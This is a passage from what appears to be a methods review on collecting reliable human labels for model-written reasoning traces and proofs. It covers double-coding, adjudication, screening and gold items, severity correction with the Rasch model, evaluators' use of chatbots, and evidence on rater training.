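The two evaluators can settle a dispute by discussion, or a third person can decide. If the team drops the disputed traces instead, the set will contain mainly easy cases, and graders will score better on it than they do in ordinary use.

In Chu and colleagues' study, a seventh annotator reviewed 823 traces, or 31.7%. The share is high because disagreement about a single step was enough to trigger a review. The annotators disagreed about the soundness of at least one step in 595 traces, but reached different verdicts on whether all the steps were sound in only about 260. A project that needs only a verdict on the whole trace could therefore avoid more than half of those 595 reviews.

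The team should record which labels came from a third person. In Yeadon and colleagues' study, a group of physicists and a debate between language models each supplied a set of labels, and the lead author combined the two sets without seeing which source had proposed which label. The lead author personally decided the labels for 42 of the 237 traces (18%), but for 16 of the 24 traces with a correct answer and faulty reasoning, which mattered most to the study. The overall share therefore understates how much the labels in this group depend on one person's judgement.

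The disputes also show where the rubric is unclear. If the team changes a rule, it has to relabel every trace the rule affects, including those on which the evaluators agreed. Otherwise the set will contain labels made under two rules, and no automated grader could match all of them. Testing the new wording requires fresh traces, because the evaluators may remember what they decided on the old ones. *Ten practices for successful study coding in research syntheses* (Nelson, Quinn and colleagues, 2025), a guide for researchers who extract data from published studies, recommends making few changes once the main round has begun and documenting each one.

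Finally, the team freezes the set by giving the traces, labels and rubric a version number, and puts later corrections into a new version. Otherwise, an automated grader's score could rise between two tests because someone had edited the labels. People are also most likely to recheck a label when a model they trust disagrees with it. They would then correct the errors that count against that model and leave the rest, which would make the model look better than it is. Klie and colleagues advise publishing each evaluator's original labels alongside the final ones. The project should keep secret any traces it will use to test new evaluators.

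### Labelling everything twice or only a sample

Having a second evaluator read every trace doubles most of the cost, so many projects label only a sample twice. *CodeTracer* (2026), which traces the mistakes of AI coding agents, had a second annotator label a random 15% of its records, and kappa was 0.73 for identifying the step that caused the failure. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark of step-by-step reasoning about a supplied text, had two pairs of annotators label different traces, and both members of each pair labelled every step. Kappa was 0.82 for whether a step was faithful to the text and 0.75 for the type of error.

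The two designs serve different purposes. A sample lets a team estimate how reliable the labels are, but the second label improves only the traces in the sample. Suppose a set has 1,000 traces, each evaluator gets 5% of labels wrong, their errors are independent, and a third person settles every dispute correctly:

| Design | Readings by the evaluators | Disputes to settle | Wrong labels left |
|---|---|---|---|
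| A random 10% labelled twice | 1,100 | about 10 | about 45 |
| Everything labelled twice | 2,000 | 95 | 2 or 3 |

The advantage shrinks if the evaluators tend to miss the same flaws. If each evaluator is still wrong on 5% of traces, but both are wrong on the same 2%, labelling everything twice leaves 20 wrong labels, while labelling only the sample twice leaves about 47.

A second reading is usually worth the money for a gold-standard set, but it may not be for a large training set. Nelson and colleagues say that double-coding everything is ideal, but they accept a random subset when resources are short. They also suggest double-coding only the essential fields. A team judging reasoning could have two people decide whether each trace is flawed and only one record the type of error.

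The sample has to be random and large enough to include enough flawed traces. *Coding linguistic elements in clinical interactions*, a guide to analysing medical conversations, suggests sampling at least 10% of the material. But a percentage alone doesn't ensure enough flawed traces, since a tenth of 1,000 traces may contain only about five.

The double-coded sample should also be spread across the whole project. In *Racial and Ethnic Representation in Preventive Intervention Research*, five coders working in changing pairs double-coded 323 of 885 studies over ten rounds and resolved their differences after each round. Reliability in the last round was above 0.70 for every measure, so one person coded each of the remaining 562. This is a sensible way to decide when coders are ready to work alone, but it can't show whether they began to disagree more afterwards. Double-coding a few more studies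 near the end would have shown this.

### The Open Proof Corpus

The Open Proof Corpus, one of the largest collections of human verdicts on model-written proofs, used double-grading on a sample. Thirteen judges graded 5,062 proofs of 1,010 problems in four weeks and found 43% of the proofs correct. Dekoninck and colleagues removed the models' names and gave the judges official solutions where these existed. Judges labelled each proof correct or incorrect and wrote a short justification. They could also decline to grade a proof or mark their verdict as uncertain, and they marked less than 3% of the proofs as uncertain.

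The team clarified the instructions after the pilot on about 300 proofs, about 35% of which had two judges. The final instructions set the threshold at a proof that would earn at least 5 of 7 points in a competition. Judges could forgive a small arithmetic slip that was easy to fix, but not leaving out long calculations or generalising from a pattern without proving it.

Over the whole project, judges graded about 10% of the proofs twice and agreed on 90.4% of these (±2.6 percentage points). Most of the disagreements came from overlooked errors rather than unclear instructions, so grading more proofs twice would have caught many mistakes.

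Dekoninck and colleagues used the agreement rate to estimate how often a single judge is wrong. Let p be the probability that a judge gives the wrong verdict. Two judges agree if both are right, which has probability (1 − p)², or if both are wrong, which has probability p². Therefore

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p² = 1 − 2p + 2p²

This rearranges to p² − p + 0.048 = 0, so p = (1 − √0.808)/2, or about 5%. (The other solution, 95%, would mean the judges were nearly always wrong.) The margin of error on the agreement rate puts p between about 3.6% and 6.5%. Around 4,500 proofs had only one judge, so at a 5% error rate roughly 230 of those verdicts are wrong, and the data don't show which ones.

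The calculation assumes that every proof has one right verdict, that all judges are equally accurate, and that their errors are independent, meaning that one judge's mistake on a proof does not make the other's more likely. The assumption of equal accuracy has little effect on the estimated average error rate. A perfect judge paired with one who is wrong 9.6% of the time would also produce 90.4% agreement, with an average error rate of 4.8%.

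The assumption of independence matters much more. In general, the average error rate equals half the disagreement rate plus the share of proofs on which both judges are wrong. Half the disagreement rate is 4.8%, and independence implies that both judges are wrong on only about 0.3% of proofs. If both had overlooked the same flaw in 3% of proofs, the average error rate would be 7.8%, with the same 90.4% agreement. The 5% estimate is therefore close to the lowest average error rate consistent with the data.

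The errors probably weren't fully independent, because some flaws are harder to spot than others. After the first several hundred proofs, judges also saw a summary by a language model, o4-mini, that pointed out possible problems. The judges said this made them faster and more accurate. The team found no significant change in how closely human verdicts matched o4-mini's own. This is reassuring, but two judges who read the same summary might still both miss a flaw it left out.

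The 90.4% figure may also combine grading done under two sets of instructions. If the tenth of proofs that judges graded twice includes the pilot proofs, about a fifth of that tenth comes from the pilot, and agreement under the final instructions could have been a little higher.

Dekoninck and colleagues also used 90.4% as the human benchmark for automated graders. GPT-5 matched the human verdicts 89.3% of the time, which they describe as close to human performance. The comparison is fair in that both figures measure agreement with fallible human labels. But if 5% of those labels are wrong, a perfect grader would match about 95% of them, so a grader that reaches the human benchmark could still improve.

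### A 500-item study of reasoning traces

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, used two evaluators to check labels that programs had already assigned. They inserted an error into a model's reasoning, made the model continue from there, and sorted the continuations by whether the model ignored the error and reached the right answer, noticed the error and corrected it, or ended with a wrong answer. A simple rule and a language model had labelled 21,238 of these continuations.

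Jia and Mu chose 500 continuations for the human check, most of them because they were likely to be difficult. They took many cases on which the language model's labels conflicted across four wordings of its instructions. An earlier pilot with one annotator had suggested that the labels for one benchmark were unreliable, so they added extra cases from it. They also included 60 cases chosen at random.

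Two annotators with a background in machine learning received separately shuffled files that hid the existing labels and the reason for choosing each case. Both used written criteria that included worked examples, and they did not discuss the cases until both had returned their files. They agreed on 97.4% of the 500 cases, with a kappa of 0.93 (95% interval 0.89 to 0.96). They always agreed on whether the model's final answer was wrong.

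The annotators could reach that perfect agreement fairly easily, because they only had to compare an answer with the correct one. Of their 13 disagreements, 12 were about whether the model had noticed or ignored the inserted error, which requires reading the reasoning. Agreement on that question was still high for a task of this kind, probably because the criteria left little to personal judgement.

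The annotators' settled labels matched the programs' labels on only 76.0% of cases. In most of the mismatches, the programs had recorded a correction when the model had carried on with the right value without mentioning the error. The extra cases from the suspect benchmark helped reveal another problem. Of 35 continuations that the programs had labelled as ending with a wrong answer, 14 had the right one, in most cases because a program had read a stray letter "A" as the model's answer. A small random sample would have contained few such cases, and the team might have overlooked the pattern.

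Jia and Mu settled the 12 main disagreements between annotators by choosing whichever label matched the programs' label, which favoured the programs. They disclose this and show that it made little difference, since leaving out those cases lowers the match from 76.0% to 75.4%. With more disagreements, the same rule could have made the programs look much more accurate than they were. It would have been better to have a third person settle the disagreements without seeing the programs' labels.

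### What two evaluators cannot show

When two evaluators disagree about whether a trace is flawed, one of them is wrong, but their labels don't show which. Their agreement rate over a whole project doesn't show whether one is less accurate, because two equally accurate evaluators can agree as often as a perfect evaluator and a careless one. If only one is careless, retraining both wastes the other's time. A manager needs further evidence, such as labels from a third person, to find out whether one or both need retraining.

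Errors that both evaluators make are harder to find, because nothing prompts anyone to look at the trace again. Chu and colleagues accepted 1,775 traces without further review because the annotators' labels matched. Their one safeguard was a check for labels that contradicted each other within a trace. If every step is supported, the trace pursues the question asked and the reasoning supports the submitted answer, that answer should be correct. In four traces, both annotators said yes to all three points but marked the answer wrong. At least one of their shared labels in each trace must have been wrong, unless the question itself was faulty.

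Such a check catches only errors that produce a contradiction. To estimate how many other errors remain, an expert has to examine a random sample of the traces on which the evaluators agreed. Klie and colleagues strongly recommend inspecting part of any finished dataset, but only 18% of the papers they reviewed reported an error rate. The sample has to be fairly large. If an expert checks 60 agreed traces and finds no mistakes, the error rate across all the agreed traces could still be about 5%.

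## Screening evaluators and checking their work

Once a project has gold-standard items, it can use them to test the people who do the ordinary labelling. It can also compare evaluators with one another, or with their own earlier labels. Each check catches different problems:

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Entry test | lack of skill or a misread rubric, before work starts | people who later tire or stop trying |
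| Hidden gold items | careless work, and changes over time | kinds of flaw that the gold items don't contain |
| Repeated items | answers that vary at random, or a standard that has shifted | a mistake that someone makes the same way twice |
| Agreement with other evaluators | someone who labels differently from the rest | mistakes that the whole group makes |

### Entry tests and luck

In 2023, OpenAI released PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 labels on individual steps of model-written mathematics solutions. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes the entry test for the main phase of the work. Every candidate labelled 30 solutions in which researchers had already marked the steps that one could reasonably call incorrect. The team admitted only people who agreed with these gold labels at least 75% of the time.

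If each solution counts as one match or one mismatch, a candidate needs 23 matches out of 30. Let p be the share of gold labels the candidate would match over an endless supply of similar solutions. The chance of passing is the sum of C(30, k) pᵏ(1 − p)³⁰⁻ᵏ for k from 23 to 30, where C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose k solutions out of 30. A candidate with p = 70% passes about 28% of the time, and one with p = 80% passes about 76% of the time. If equal numbers of these two groups apply, roughly a quarter of the people admitted will be below the standard.

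Other projects have used much shorter tests. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked candidates to find the first major mistake in each of four solutions on which three of the researchers had agreed. Candidates needed three right answers, and 21 of 91 qualified. Kang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *RECAP*, had ten people rank three reasoning chains about the same image. Before starting work, each person had to reach a kappa of at least 0.70 against reference rankings on five samples.

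Suppose that this kappa compares which chain each person ranked first, and that chance agreement is one third. A kappa of 0.70 then requires 80% agreement, or four matches out of five. The table gives the chance of passing each test, with a longer one for comparison:

| True agreement | 3 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 23 of 30 | 75 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 48% | 34% | 4% | under 1% |
| 70% | 65% | 53% | 28% | 16% |
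| 80% | 82% | 74% | 76% | 91% |
| 90% | 95% | 92% | 99% | over 99% |

Someone with 60% agreement has a true kappa of only 0.40, but would pass the five-item test a third of the time. Someone with a true kappa of 0.70 would fail it a quarter of the time. Even a perfect score doesn't show that someone's kappa is at least 0.70, because a person with 55% agreement gets all five right one time in 20. Ruling out agreement below 80% with the same confidence would take 14 correct answers in a row. If the task had only two labels, split three to two, a single mistake would lower kappa to 0.55 or 0.62, so only a perfect score would pass. By contrast, *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019) calculated kappa for two annotators only if they had at least 50 judgements in common.

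In the main task, kappa among Kang and colleagues' ten evaluators was 0.55 for how well a chain used the image and 0.48 for coherence. These values don't prove that the entry test let weak evaluators through, because two people who each match a reference 80% of the time, and make their mistakes independently, agree with each other only about 66% of the time, a kappa of 0.49. The test was too short to show whether these evaluators were that accurate.

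An entry test can do most of the screening. In *Microtask crowdsourcing for disease mention annotation in PubMed abstracts* (2014), 145 of the 346 people who took the test passed and went on to work. The project later blocked only one of them based on hidden gold items. But passing a test doesn't show that someone can handle a longer run of tasks. *Needle in a Haystack* (2022) describes a search for reliable crowd workers to judge summaries. Of the 26 people who passed its first test, only 12 got through a second stage of ten tasks.

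Some projects screen workers partly by their record. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) recruited people with an approval rating of at least 95% from Prolific, a platform for paid online studies. That filter probably excludes very few people. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers on Prolific approved more than 99% of the submissions they ruled on.

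### Hidden gold items and repeated items

Lightman and colleagues collected most of their labels in ten rounds. In each round they designated 10 to 20 problems as quality checks and mixed them at random with the ordinary ones. They removed labelers whose quality slipped too far, and used the results to prepare teaching material on common mistakes.

A single round of hidden check items is a weak test of an evaluator. Suppose a project hides 20 items in each round and removes anyone who matches the reference answer on fewer than 15. An evaluator whose accuracy has fallen to 65% has a 25% chance of passing the round. A good evaluator with 85% accuracy has a 7% chance of failing any one round, but a 50% chance of failing at least once in ten rounds. A manager should therefore combine several rounds, or read the items that someone got wrong, before removing anyone.

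The share of flawed items in a gold set matters as much as the size of the set. If only 10% are flawed, an evaluator who calls every item sound will score 90%. Lightman and colleagues avoided this problem by checking whether evaluators found the marked errors. The argument-quality project also discarded the work of annotators who answered "yes" unusually often.

Gold items should have answers that are certain and should resemble the rest of the workload, according to *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025). These two aims can conflict, because the traces with the most certain labels are often the easiest. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, for example, took its four test questions from items with very high annotator agreement. Such questions catch inattentive annotators, but not those who miss subtle flaws. The best gold items for reasoning traces probably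 contain a flaw that is hard to find but indisputable once pointed out.

A project also needs enough test questions, because workers start to recognise and flag repeated ones when the pool is small (*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, 2021). In the argument-quality project, at least a fifth of each annotator's judgements were on test questions. That proportion is affordable for short arguments but expensive for proofs that take 90 minutes each to grade, as in Hard2Verify.

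Repeating an item tests whether an evaluator rates it similarly both times, and it requires no gold label. *Telepresence Video Quality Assessment* (2022) put five gold videos into the first half of each session and repeated five other videos in the second half. This check would be harder with reasoning traces. A person who remembers finding a sign error will report it again without rereading the proof, so the repeat has to come much later.

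### What removing people does to the numbers

Uesato and colleagues had two people label 20% of their training problems and removed every evaluator whose agreement with the others was below 75%. This affected 4 of the 21 evaluators and 21% of the labelled training data. The remaining evaluators agreed 92% of the time on the first incorrect step, with a kappa of 0.915.

The researchers acknowledge that these figures are slightly too high, because they measured agreement on the same problems they had used to decide whom to remove. They expect the effect to be small, since most evaluators either agreed often or clearly didn't. They also read the disputed solutions and found that the four evaluators had typically made errors, which is the best justification for removing them.

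Among the evaluators who remained after screening, agreement was much lower on the traces that the team used to evaluate its models, all of which had correct final answers. Evaluators agreed on 87% of these traces, but kappa was only 0.34. Uesato and colleagues explain that errors behind a right answer can be subtle, whereas a wrong answer usually results from a fairly clear mistake. Flaws were also rarer in this set, which lowers kappa. If the evaluators used the label "flawed" equally often, the two figures imply a specific agreement on that label of only about 40%.

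A project that removes people for disagreeing can also lose its best evaluator. Suppose that A, B and C judge 100 traces, of which 80 are sound, 10 have an obvious flaw and 10 have a subtle one. A and B find only the obvious flaws, while C finds all 20:

| | With C | Without C |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement between pairs | 93% | 100% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Subtle flaws that someone has marked | 10 | 0 |

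C agrees with the others 90% of the time on average, compared with 95% each for A and B, so a rule based on agreement would remove C first. The published coefficient would then be perfect, but the remaining evaluators would have marked none of the subtle flaws.

Gold items with wrong labels can penalise careful evaluators. In *Crowd-based Multi-Predicate Screening of Papers in Literature Reviews* (2018), nearly half of the crowd's apparent misclassifications were either errors in the gold labels or cases the researchers themselves were unsure about after reading the abstract closely.

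Evaluators who disagree with their peers have a better chance of being judged fairly when their work is checked against adjudicated labels. Liang, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *MathDebugger*, used this method for a benchmark of 4,000 mathematics questions and 2,000 answers, many of them faulty. They recruited 30 science and engineering graduate students and 10 reviewers. Annotators solved each question before judging it and wrote a justification when they found an error, and two reviewers independently checked every label. The project discarded all work by annotators whose labels matched the adjudicated ones less than 90% of the time. The work took two months and cost about $50,000, or roughly $8 per item.

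Under this rule, C would score 100%, and A and B would score 90%, just enough to stay. The rule depends on reviewers who can recognise a subtle flaw when C points it out. It can also be unfair to annotators who get harder items. Kappa for whether an item was correct was 0.87 to 0.88 on Liang and colleagues' simple items and 0.72 to 0.76 on the challenging ones, so an annotator with mostly challenging items would be more likely to fall below 90%.

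Any project that removes evaluators should report agreement before and after removing them, along with how many people and labels it lost. Calculating the later agreement figure on new traces avoids the bias that Uesato and colleagues describe.

### Severity and drift

Drift is a change in an evaluator's accuracy or severity (the steady tendency to give lower scores) as the work goes on. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a guide to testing how well people work with AI, notes that severity can drift and needs monitoring. For example, an evaluator might count a skipped routine step as a flaw in the first week but let it pass after reading several hundred traces that skip such steps.

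If the project sends out one model's traces in March and another's in May, drift toward leniency will make the second model look better. Mixing both models' traces in every batch prevents this. Gold items spread over the whole project can help detect drift. They are especially useful when all evaluators become more lenient together, because their agreement may then stay the same.

### Estimating severity with the Rasch model

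The many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre introduced in 1989, estimates the quality of the traces and the severity of the evaluators together. For two neighbouring scores, k − 1 and k, it assumes that

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − λ − τₖ

Pₖ is the probability that an evaluator gives a trace the score k on one criterion of the rubric, and log is the natural logarithm. θ is the quality of the trace, δ is the difficulty of scoring well on the criterion, and λ is the evaluator's severity. The threshold τₖ is how hard it is to move up from k − 1 to k. The odds of the higher score rise with the quality of the trace and fall with the evaluator's severity.

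With one criterion, two labels, and δ and τ set to zero, the log odds of "sound" are θ − λ. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose evaluators A and B judge the same 100 traces, all equally good. A calls 73 of them sound, which gives log odds of log(73/27), or about 1.0. B calls 50 sound, which gives log odds of 0. Since the traces are the same, B's severity must be about 1.0 higher than A's.

Evaluator B is stricter than evaluator A by 1 in log odds. A calls 73% of model X's traces sound, and B calls 60% of model Y's traces sound. B's 60% corresponds to log odds of 0.4, and removing the difference in severity raises this to 1.4, so A would have called about 80% of model Y's traces sound. Model Y therefore scores higher than model X after the adjustment, although its raw percentage is lower.

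The correction is uncertain. With 100 shared traces, the 95% interval for the difference in severity runs from about 0.4 to 1.6, which gives a range of 69% to 88% for Y's corrected rate. If A and B had shared no traces, it would have been impossible to tell whether B was stricter or model Y was worse. Gold items that every evaluator labels provide the necessary overlap.

The model also assumes that an evaluator is equally severe about everything. Someone who is harsh only about geometry violates this assumption, and an analyst can find such cases by looking for scores that the model predicts badly. Correcting for severity helps little when severity isn't the main problem, as with the physicians in the HealthBench analysis.

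Researchers have recently begun to use the model in AI evaluation. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) uses it to separate the quality of AI output from the severity of its raters. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits it separately to human and automated ratings of summaries.

It can also reveal a badly designed scale. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine language models rate online comments for signs of hate speech. On the question about violence, the thresholds were out of order, so a higher answer didn't reliably mean a more violent comment. But Krippendorff's alpha was 0.758, a fairly high value that didn't reveal the problem. A project that scores proofs from 1 to 5 could check in the same way whether its evaluators use 3 as a step between 2 and 4.

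### Pay and care

A flat fee per trace rewards speed, since someone who skims a proof in 20 minutes earns several times as much per hour as someone who reads it for 90. Hourly pay removes that incentive but doesn't reward care. Uesato and colleagues had a policy of paying at least a living wage, which is a good reason to expect that evaluators were treated fairly but doesn't show that their labels were better.

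*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* proposes tying pay to performance on gold items and recommends using a few tens to a hundred of them. The number of items affects how much an evaluator gains by improving. Suppose a project pays a $100 bonus to anyone who matches at least 75% of the gold labels. Given the pass rates above, an evaluator who takes more care and improves from 70% to 80% accuracy raises their expected bonus from $28 to $76 with 30 items, and from $16 to $91 with 100.

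Paying by results can also lead people to guess what the employer wants. In the literature-screening study, workers in earlier experiments had complained that an answer option was missing and that they didn't know which answer would qualify for payment. A project that pays for matching labels needs to let evaluators say when a trace is ambiguous without losing money.

There is little direct evidence that higher pay makes people judge reasoning more carefully. Sehgal and colleagues found that workers were more likely to get help from ChatGPT on better-paid studies, even after accounting for task length. Pay may not be the cause, since better-paid studies may have been harder, but the result gives no reason to think that raising pay is enough to ensure careful work.

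### When evaluators ask a language model

An evaluator who pastes a trace into a chatbot and copies its verdict may well label accurately, since today's models are good at finding errors. But the label is then a model's judgement, when the project paid for a human's. If two evaluators use the same model, they will also share its mistakes, and their agreement will look better than it should.

Most estimates of how often workers use AI to complete their tasks come from workers' own reports or from unreliable detection software. Sehgal and colleagues observed it directly by matching the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with their records on Prolific. Of 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, 1% involved help from ChatGPT, with no detectable increase over time. But 68% of the workers had used it for a submission at least once, and 5% of them accounted for 64% of the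 submissions with AI help.

Other estimates are much higher. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 30–40% of crowd workers used language models to produce text, and a 2025 study in which 34% of Prolific participants said they had used one to answer open-ended questions. In the paper's own survey, 44 of the 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers had noticed such use. These figures are compatible with Sehgal and colleagues' 1%, because they count people or projects rather than submissions, and because workers are more tempted to use a language model when they have to write an answer.

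None of these studies measured people who judge reasoning traces for a living. The rate of AI use could be higher among them, since Sehgal and colleagues found more AI help on longer tasks, and checking a proof is long and tiring. Their 1% figure excludes other chatbots, which three quarters of the workers also used. Heavy use by a few people is a particular risk for small teams. If 5% of recruits rely heavily on a chatbot, a team of ten has a 40% chance of including at least one, and that person might label a tenth of the data.

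Current safeguards are weak. Prolific's detector checks only open-ended answers, but about half of the submissions with AI help involved a choice, a rating or another fixed kind of answer, which is how most evaluators record their verdicts. Researchers approved 99.6% of the submissions with AI help, including all 60 for which the instructions had explicitly banned AI and a payment decision was recorded. The researchers surveyed by Velutharambath and colleagues mostly relied on writing style and unusually fast completion to detect AI use, though neither proves it.

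Ordinary gold items won't catch evaluators who use a model to do their work, because a good model will judge those items correctly. A project could include gold traces that leading models are known to misjudge, and look for evaluators who make the same mistakes. It would have to replace those traces as the models improve.

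## What training does to reliability

Training is meant to change how evaluators judge once they have passed screening. James lists insufficient training among the possible causes of low agreement, along with unclear instructions and subjective tasks. Most experiments on whether training helps come from outside AI, especially research on rating people's job performance.

### Kinds of training

The cheapest method is to have evaluators read the rubric, perhaps with a list of common pitfalls, but they can easily skim it. Training can also include worked examples, which are traces scored by an expert with a reason for each score. When evaluators practice with feedback, they score a trace themselves and then see the gold label and an explanation. The PRM800K team's teaching material on common mistakes served a similar purpose. Evaluators can also discuss their practice scores in a group calibration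 meeting, usually with a trainer who explains how the rubric applies.

Frame-of-reference training combines several methods to teach evaluators the same standard. For a rubric that scores proofs from 1 to 5, a trainer would explain each level and show a proof that earned a 2 and one that earned a 4. Evaluators would then score new proofs, compare their scores with an expert's and discuss the differences.

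Rater-error training instead warns people about bad habits such as leniency, central tendency (avoiding the ends of the scale) and halo (letting one strong or weak quality affect all the other scores). An evaluator shows halo by giving a proof a high score for correctness because its style is elegant. Early courses defined these habits and showed graphs of the score patterns they produce, according to the literature review in Raczynski's dissertation on training essay raters (2014).

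### Three outcomes that studies confuse

Training can change how often evaluators agree with each other, how often they agree with the gold labels, and how often they are right. If the trainer teaches a mistaken rule, some of these rates can rise while others fall.

Suppose a project has 100 traces, of which 60 are sound and 20 contain an obvious error. In the other 20, a general claim is supported only by checking a few numbers. That is a gap in the reasoning, so 40 traces are flawed. But the trainer thinks that checking a few cases is enough, and those 20 traces are marked as sound in the gold labels.

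Before training, evaluators A and B both judge the first 80 traces correctly. Of the last 20, both flag 10 as flawed, each flags 4 that the other accepts, and both accept 2. The trainer then teaches them to accept all 20.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| A and B agree with each other | 92% | 100% |
| Each agrees with the gold labels | 86% | 100% |
| Each is right | 94% | 80% |

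The project's own records would show that the training had worked perfectly. The first two figures would also have risen to 100% if the trainer had taught the correct rule and fixed the gold labels, so those figures can't show whether the rule was right.

Much of the research on training calls the second outcome "accuracy." Nobody knows the true quality of a manager's performance or a student's essay, so researchers measure how close the ratings come to experts' scores. Their results show whether training can pass on the experts' standard. In the next two sections, "accuracy" means closeness to experts' scores.

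### Evidence from personnel ratings

Rater-error training became popular because it made scores look better. In a 1978 experiment that Raczynski describes, students who had an hour of it gave their instructors fewer lenient or uniform ratings. Two years later, Bernardin and Pence randomly assigned 72 students to no training, rater-error training, or an early form of frame-of-reference training. The rater-error group showed less leniency and halo, but its ratings were significantly less accurate than those of either other group.

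Borman (1979), in *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, also found that training reduced halo without improving accuracy. His result is harder to interpret because, as Raczynski points out, the experts had used a different rating scale from the people they were compared with.

A likely reason for these results is that suspicious scoring patterns are sometimes correct. If a strong model writes 90 good proofs out of 100, a careful evaluator should give mostly high scores. Someone who has learned to distrust a long run of 5s may start marking good proofs down. *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy*, a meta-analysis of ten studies, found an average correlation of only 0.05 between accuracy and measures of halo, leniency and use of a narrow range of scores. When an evaluator gives unusually high scores, a manager should check some of those scores before retraining the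 person.

Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, tested both approaches in one experiment. She randomly assigned 108 people to rater-error training, accuracy training (a form of frame-of-reference training), both or neither, and had them rate people on video. Accuracy training made ratings more accurate and less lenient, while rater-error training reduced halo but had no effect on accuracy. In Raczynski's account of the version published in 1984, people who had only frame-of-reference training were the most accurate, ahead of those who had both.

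In *Rater training for performance appraisal* (1994), Woehr and Huffcutt combined 29 studies to compare how four kinds of training affected halo, leniency, rating accuracy, and accuracy in observing what someone had done. Frame-of-reference training had a large positive effect on accuracy, according to Raczynski. By convention, a large effect is about 0.8 standard deviations or more. At 0.8, the average trained rater would do better than about 79% of untrained ones.

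In *Rater training revisited*, Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012) repeated the analysis with more than four times as many studies and again found that frame-of-reference training improved accuracy. The improvement was greatest when researchers measured Borman's differential accuracy or accuracy about specific behaviour. Borman's measure is based on the correlation between a rater's scores and the experts' scores, and a correlation can't show whether training also brings the rater's severity closer to the experts'.

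These studies tested whole training courses, so it is hard to tell which part worked. *Rater training* (McCusker and Hauenstein, 2017) separated the parts and compared them with a more demanding control group than earlier studies had used. Repeated practice improved accuracy, especially with feedback. Lessons about the rating standard increased agreement among raters but did not make them more accurate than the control group, so measuring only agreement would have made the lessons look effective.

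If the same holds for reasoning traces, a team with two hours for training should spend most of that time on practice with feedback. But frame-of-reference training probably helps more with disagreements over standards, such as how much detail a proof needs, than with overlooked errors, such as a wrong sign on the fourth page. In the Open Proof Corpus, most disagreements came from overlooked errors.

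### Evidence from essays and surgery

Raczynski tested whether group meetings are worth their cost by randomly assigning 66 people who scored essays for a US state writing exam to one of two forms of frame-of-reference training. One group worked through the materials at their own pace and could talk to a trainer individually. The other studied the same materials in a class with discussion. Everyone then scored the same 50 essays, and Raczynski counted how often their scores exactly matched those the experts had agreed on.

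He had expected the class to do better because its members could learn from one another, but the two methods were equally effective. Everyone received training, so the experiment can't show how much either method helped. It does suggest that a team can save the expense of meetings if evaluators get good examples and a chance to ask questions. The team might still want to meet while the rubric is new, since discussion can reveal wording that several people have misread.

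Training seems to change some scoring habits more easily than others. Raczynski describes a 1998 study by Weigle in which 16 raters scored essays before and after training. They became more consistent with themselves but still differed in severity. The study had no control group, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

In Davis (2014), experienced teachers scored responses to a language test. Training increased their agreement with each other and with reference scores. Further experience changed their scoring patterns little, although agreement with the reference scores kept rising slightly. Davis suggests that the example responses the teachers saw before training may have been enough for them to apply the scale. Evaluators who already know the subject may therefore need less training than newcomers.

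In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity of technical skill assessments*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training. The surgeons then used four assessment tools to rate trainees' stitching and knot tying. Training had no significant effect.

With about 23 people in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations in a score measured for each person, but would probably miss a difference of 0.3. The result is some evidence against a large benefit, but a small one remains possible. Surgeons may also have less to learn about judging stitches than students do about judging managers, and the same may be true of mathematicians who grade proofs.

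### Evidence from language annotation

*What Determines Inter-Coder Agreement in Manual Annotations?* (Bayerl and Paul, 2011) combined 346 agreement figures from 96 studies. Annotators in these studies transcribed speech sounds, marked features such as intonation, or chose which meaning of a word applied. Average agreement was 81% with training and 70% without. It was 86% in studies with intensive training and 75% in those with brief training. Training counted as intensive if it was described in terms such as "extensive" or reported to have lasted at least two days.

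The difference between brief and intensive training suggests that a short introduction may achieve little. For intonation and similar features, agreement was 93% after intensive training and 83% after either brief training or none. For speech sounds, average agreement was 78% after intensive training, 67% after brief training and 26% with none, but the last figure comes from only three results. Training made no significant difference to agreement on word meanings, and few of those studies reported how intensive it was.

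These comparisons are between different projects, so training may not explain the whole gap. Some studies used untrained people to find out how low agreement could go. Other teams may have kept training their annotators until agreement reached the level they wanted to publish. Only about a third of the studies reported whether the annotators had received any training.

The same analysis also shows why agreement is a weak measure of success. For intonation and similar features, groups of experts and groups of novices each agreed 87% of the time, but mixed groups agreed only 78%. Experts and novices had apparently learned different standards, and high agreement within each group could not show which standard was better.

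Annotators may also forget what they have learned. Bayerl and Paul cite research suggesting that training effects fade, and they recommend repeated checks and retraining. But in a 1975 experiment that Raczynski describes, trained interviewers still made fewer rating errors than untrained ones six months later.

### Evidence from judging model text

*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) tested whether crowd workers could tell human writing from machine writing. The researchers showed them stories, news articles and recipes, half written by people and half by GPT-3, a leading language model at the time. Because the researchers knew the source of each text, they could measure whether the workers were right. Untrained workers identified the source correctly 49.9% of the time, no better than chance.

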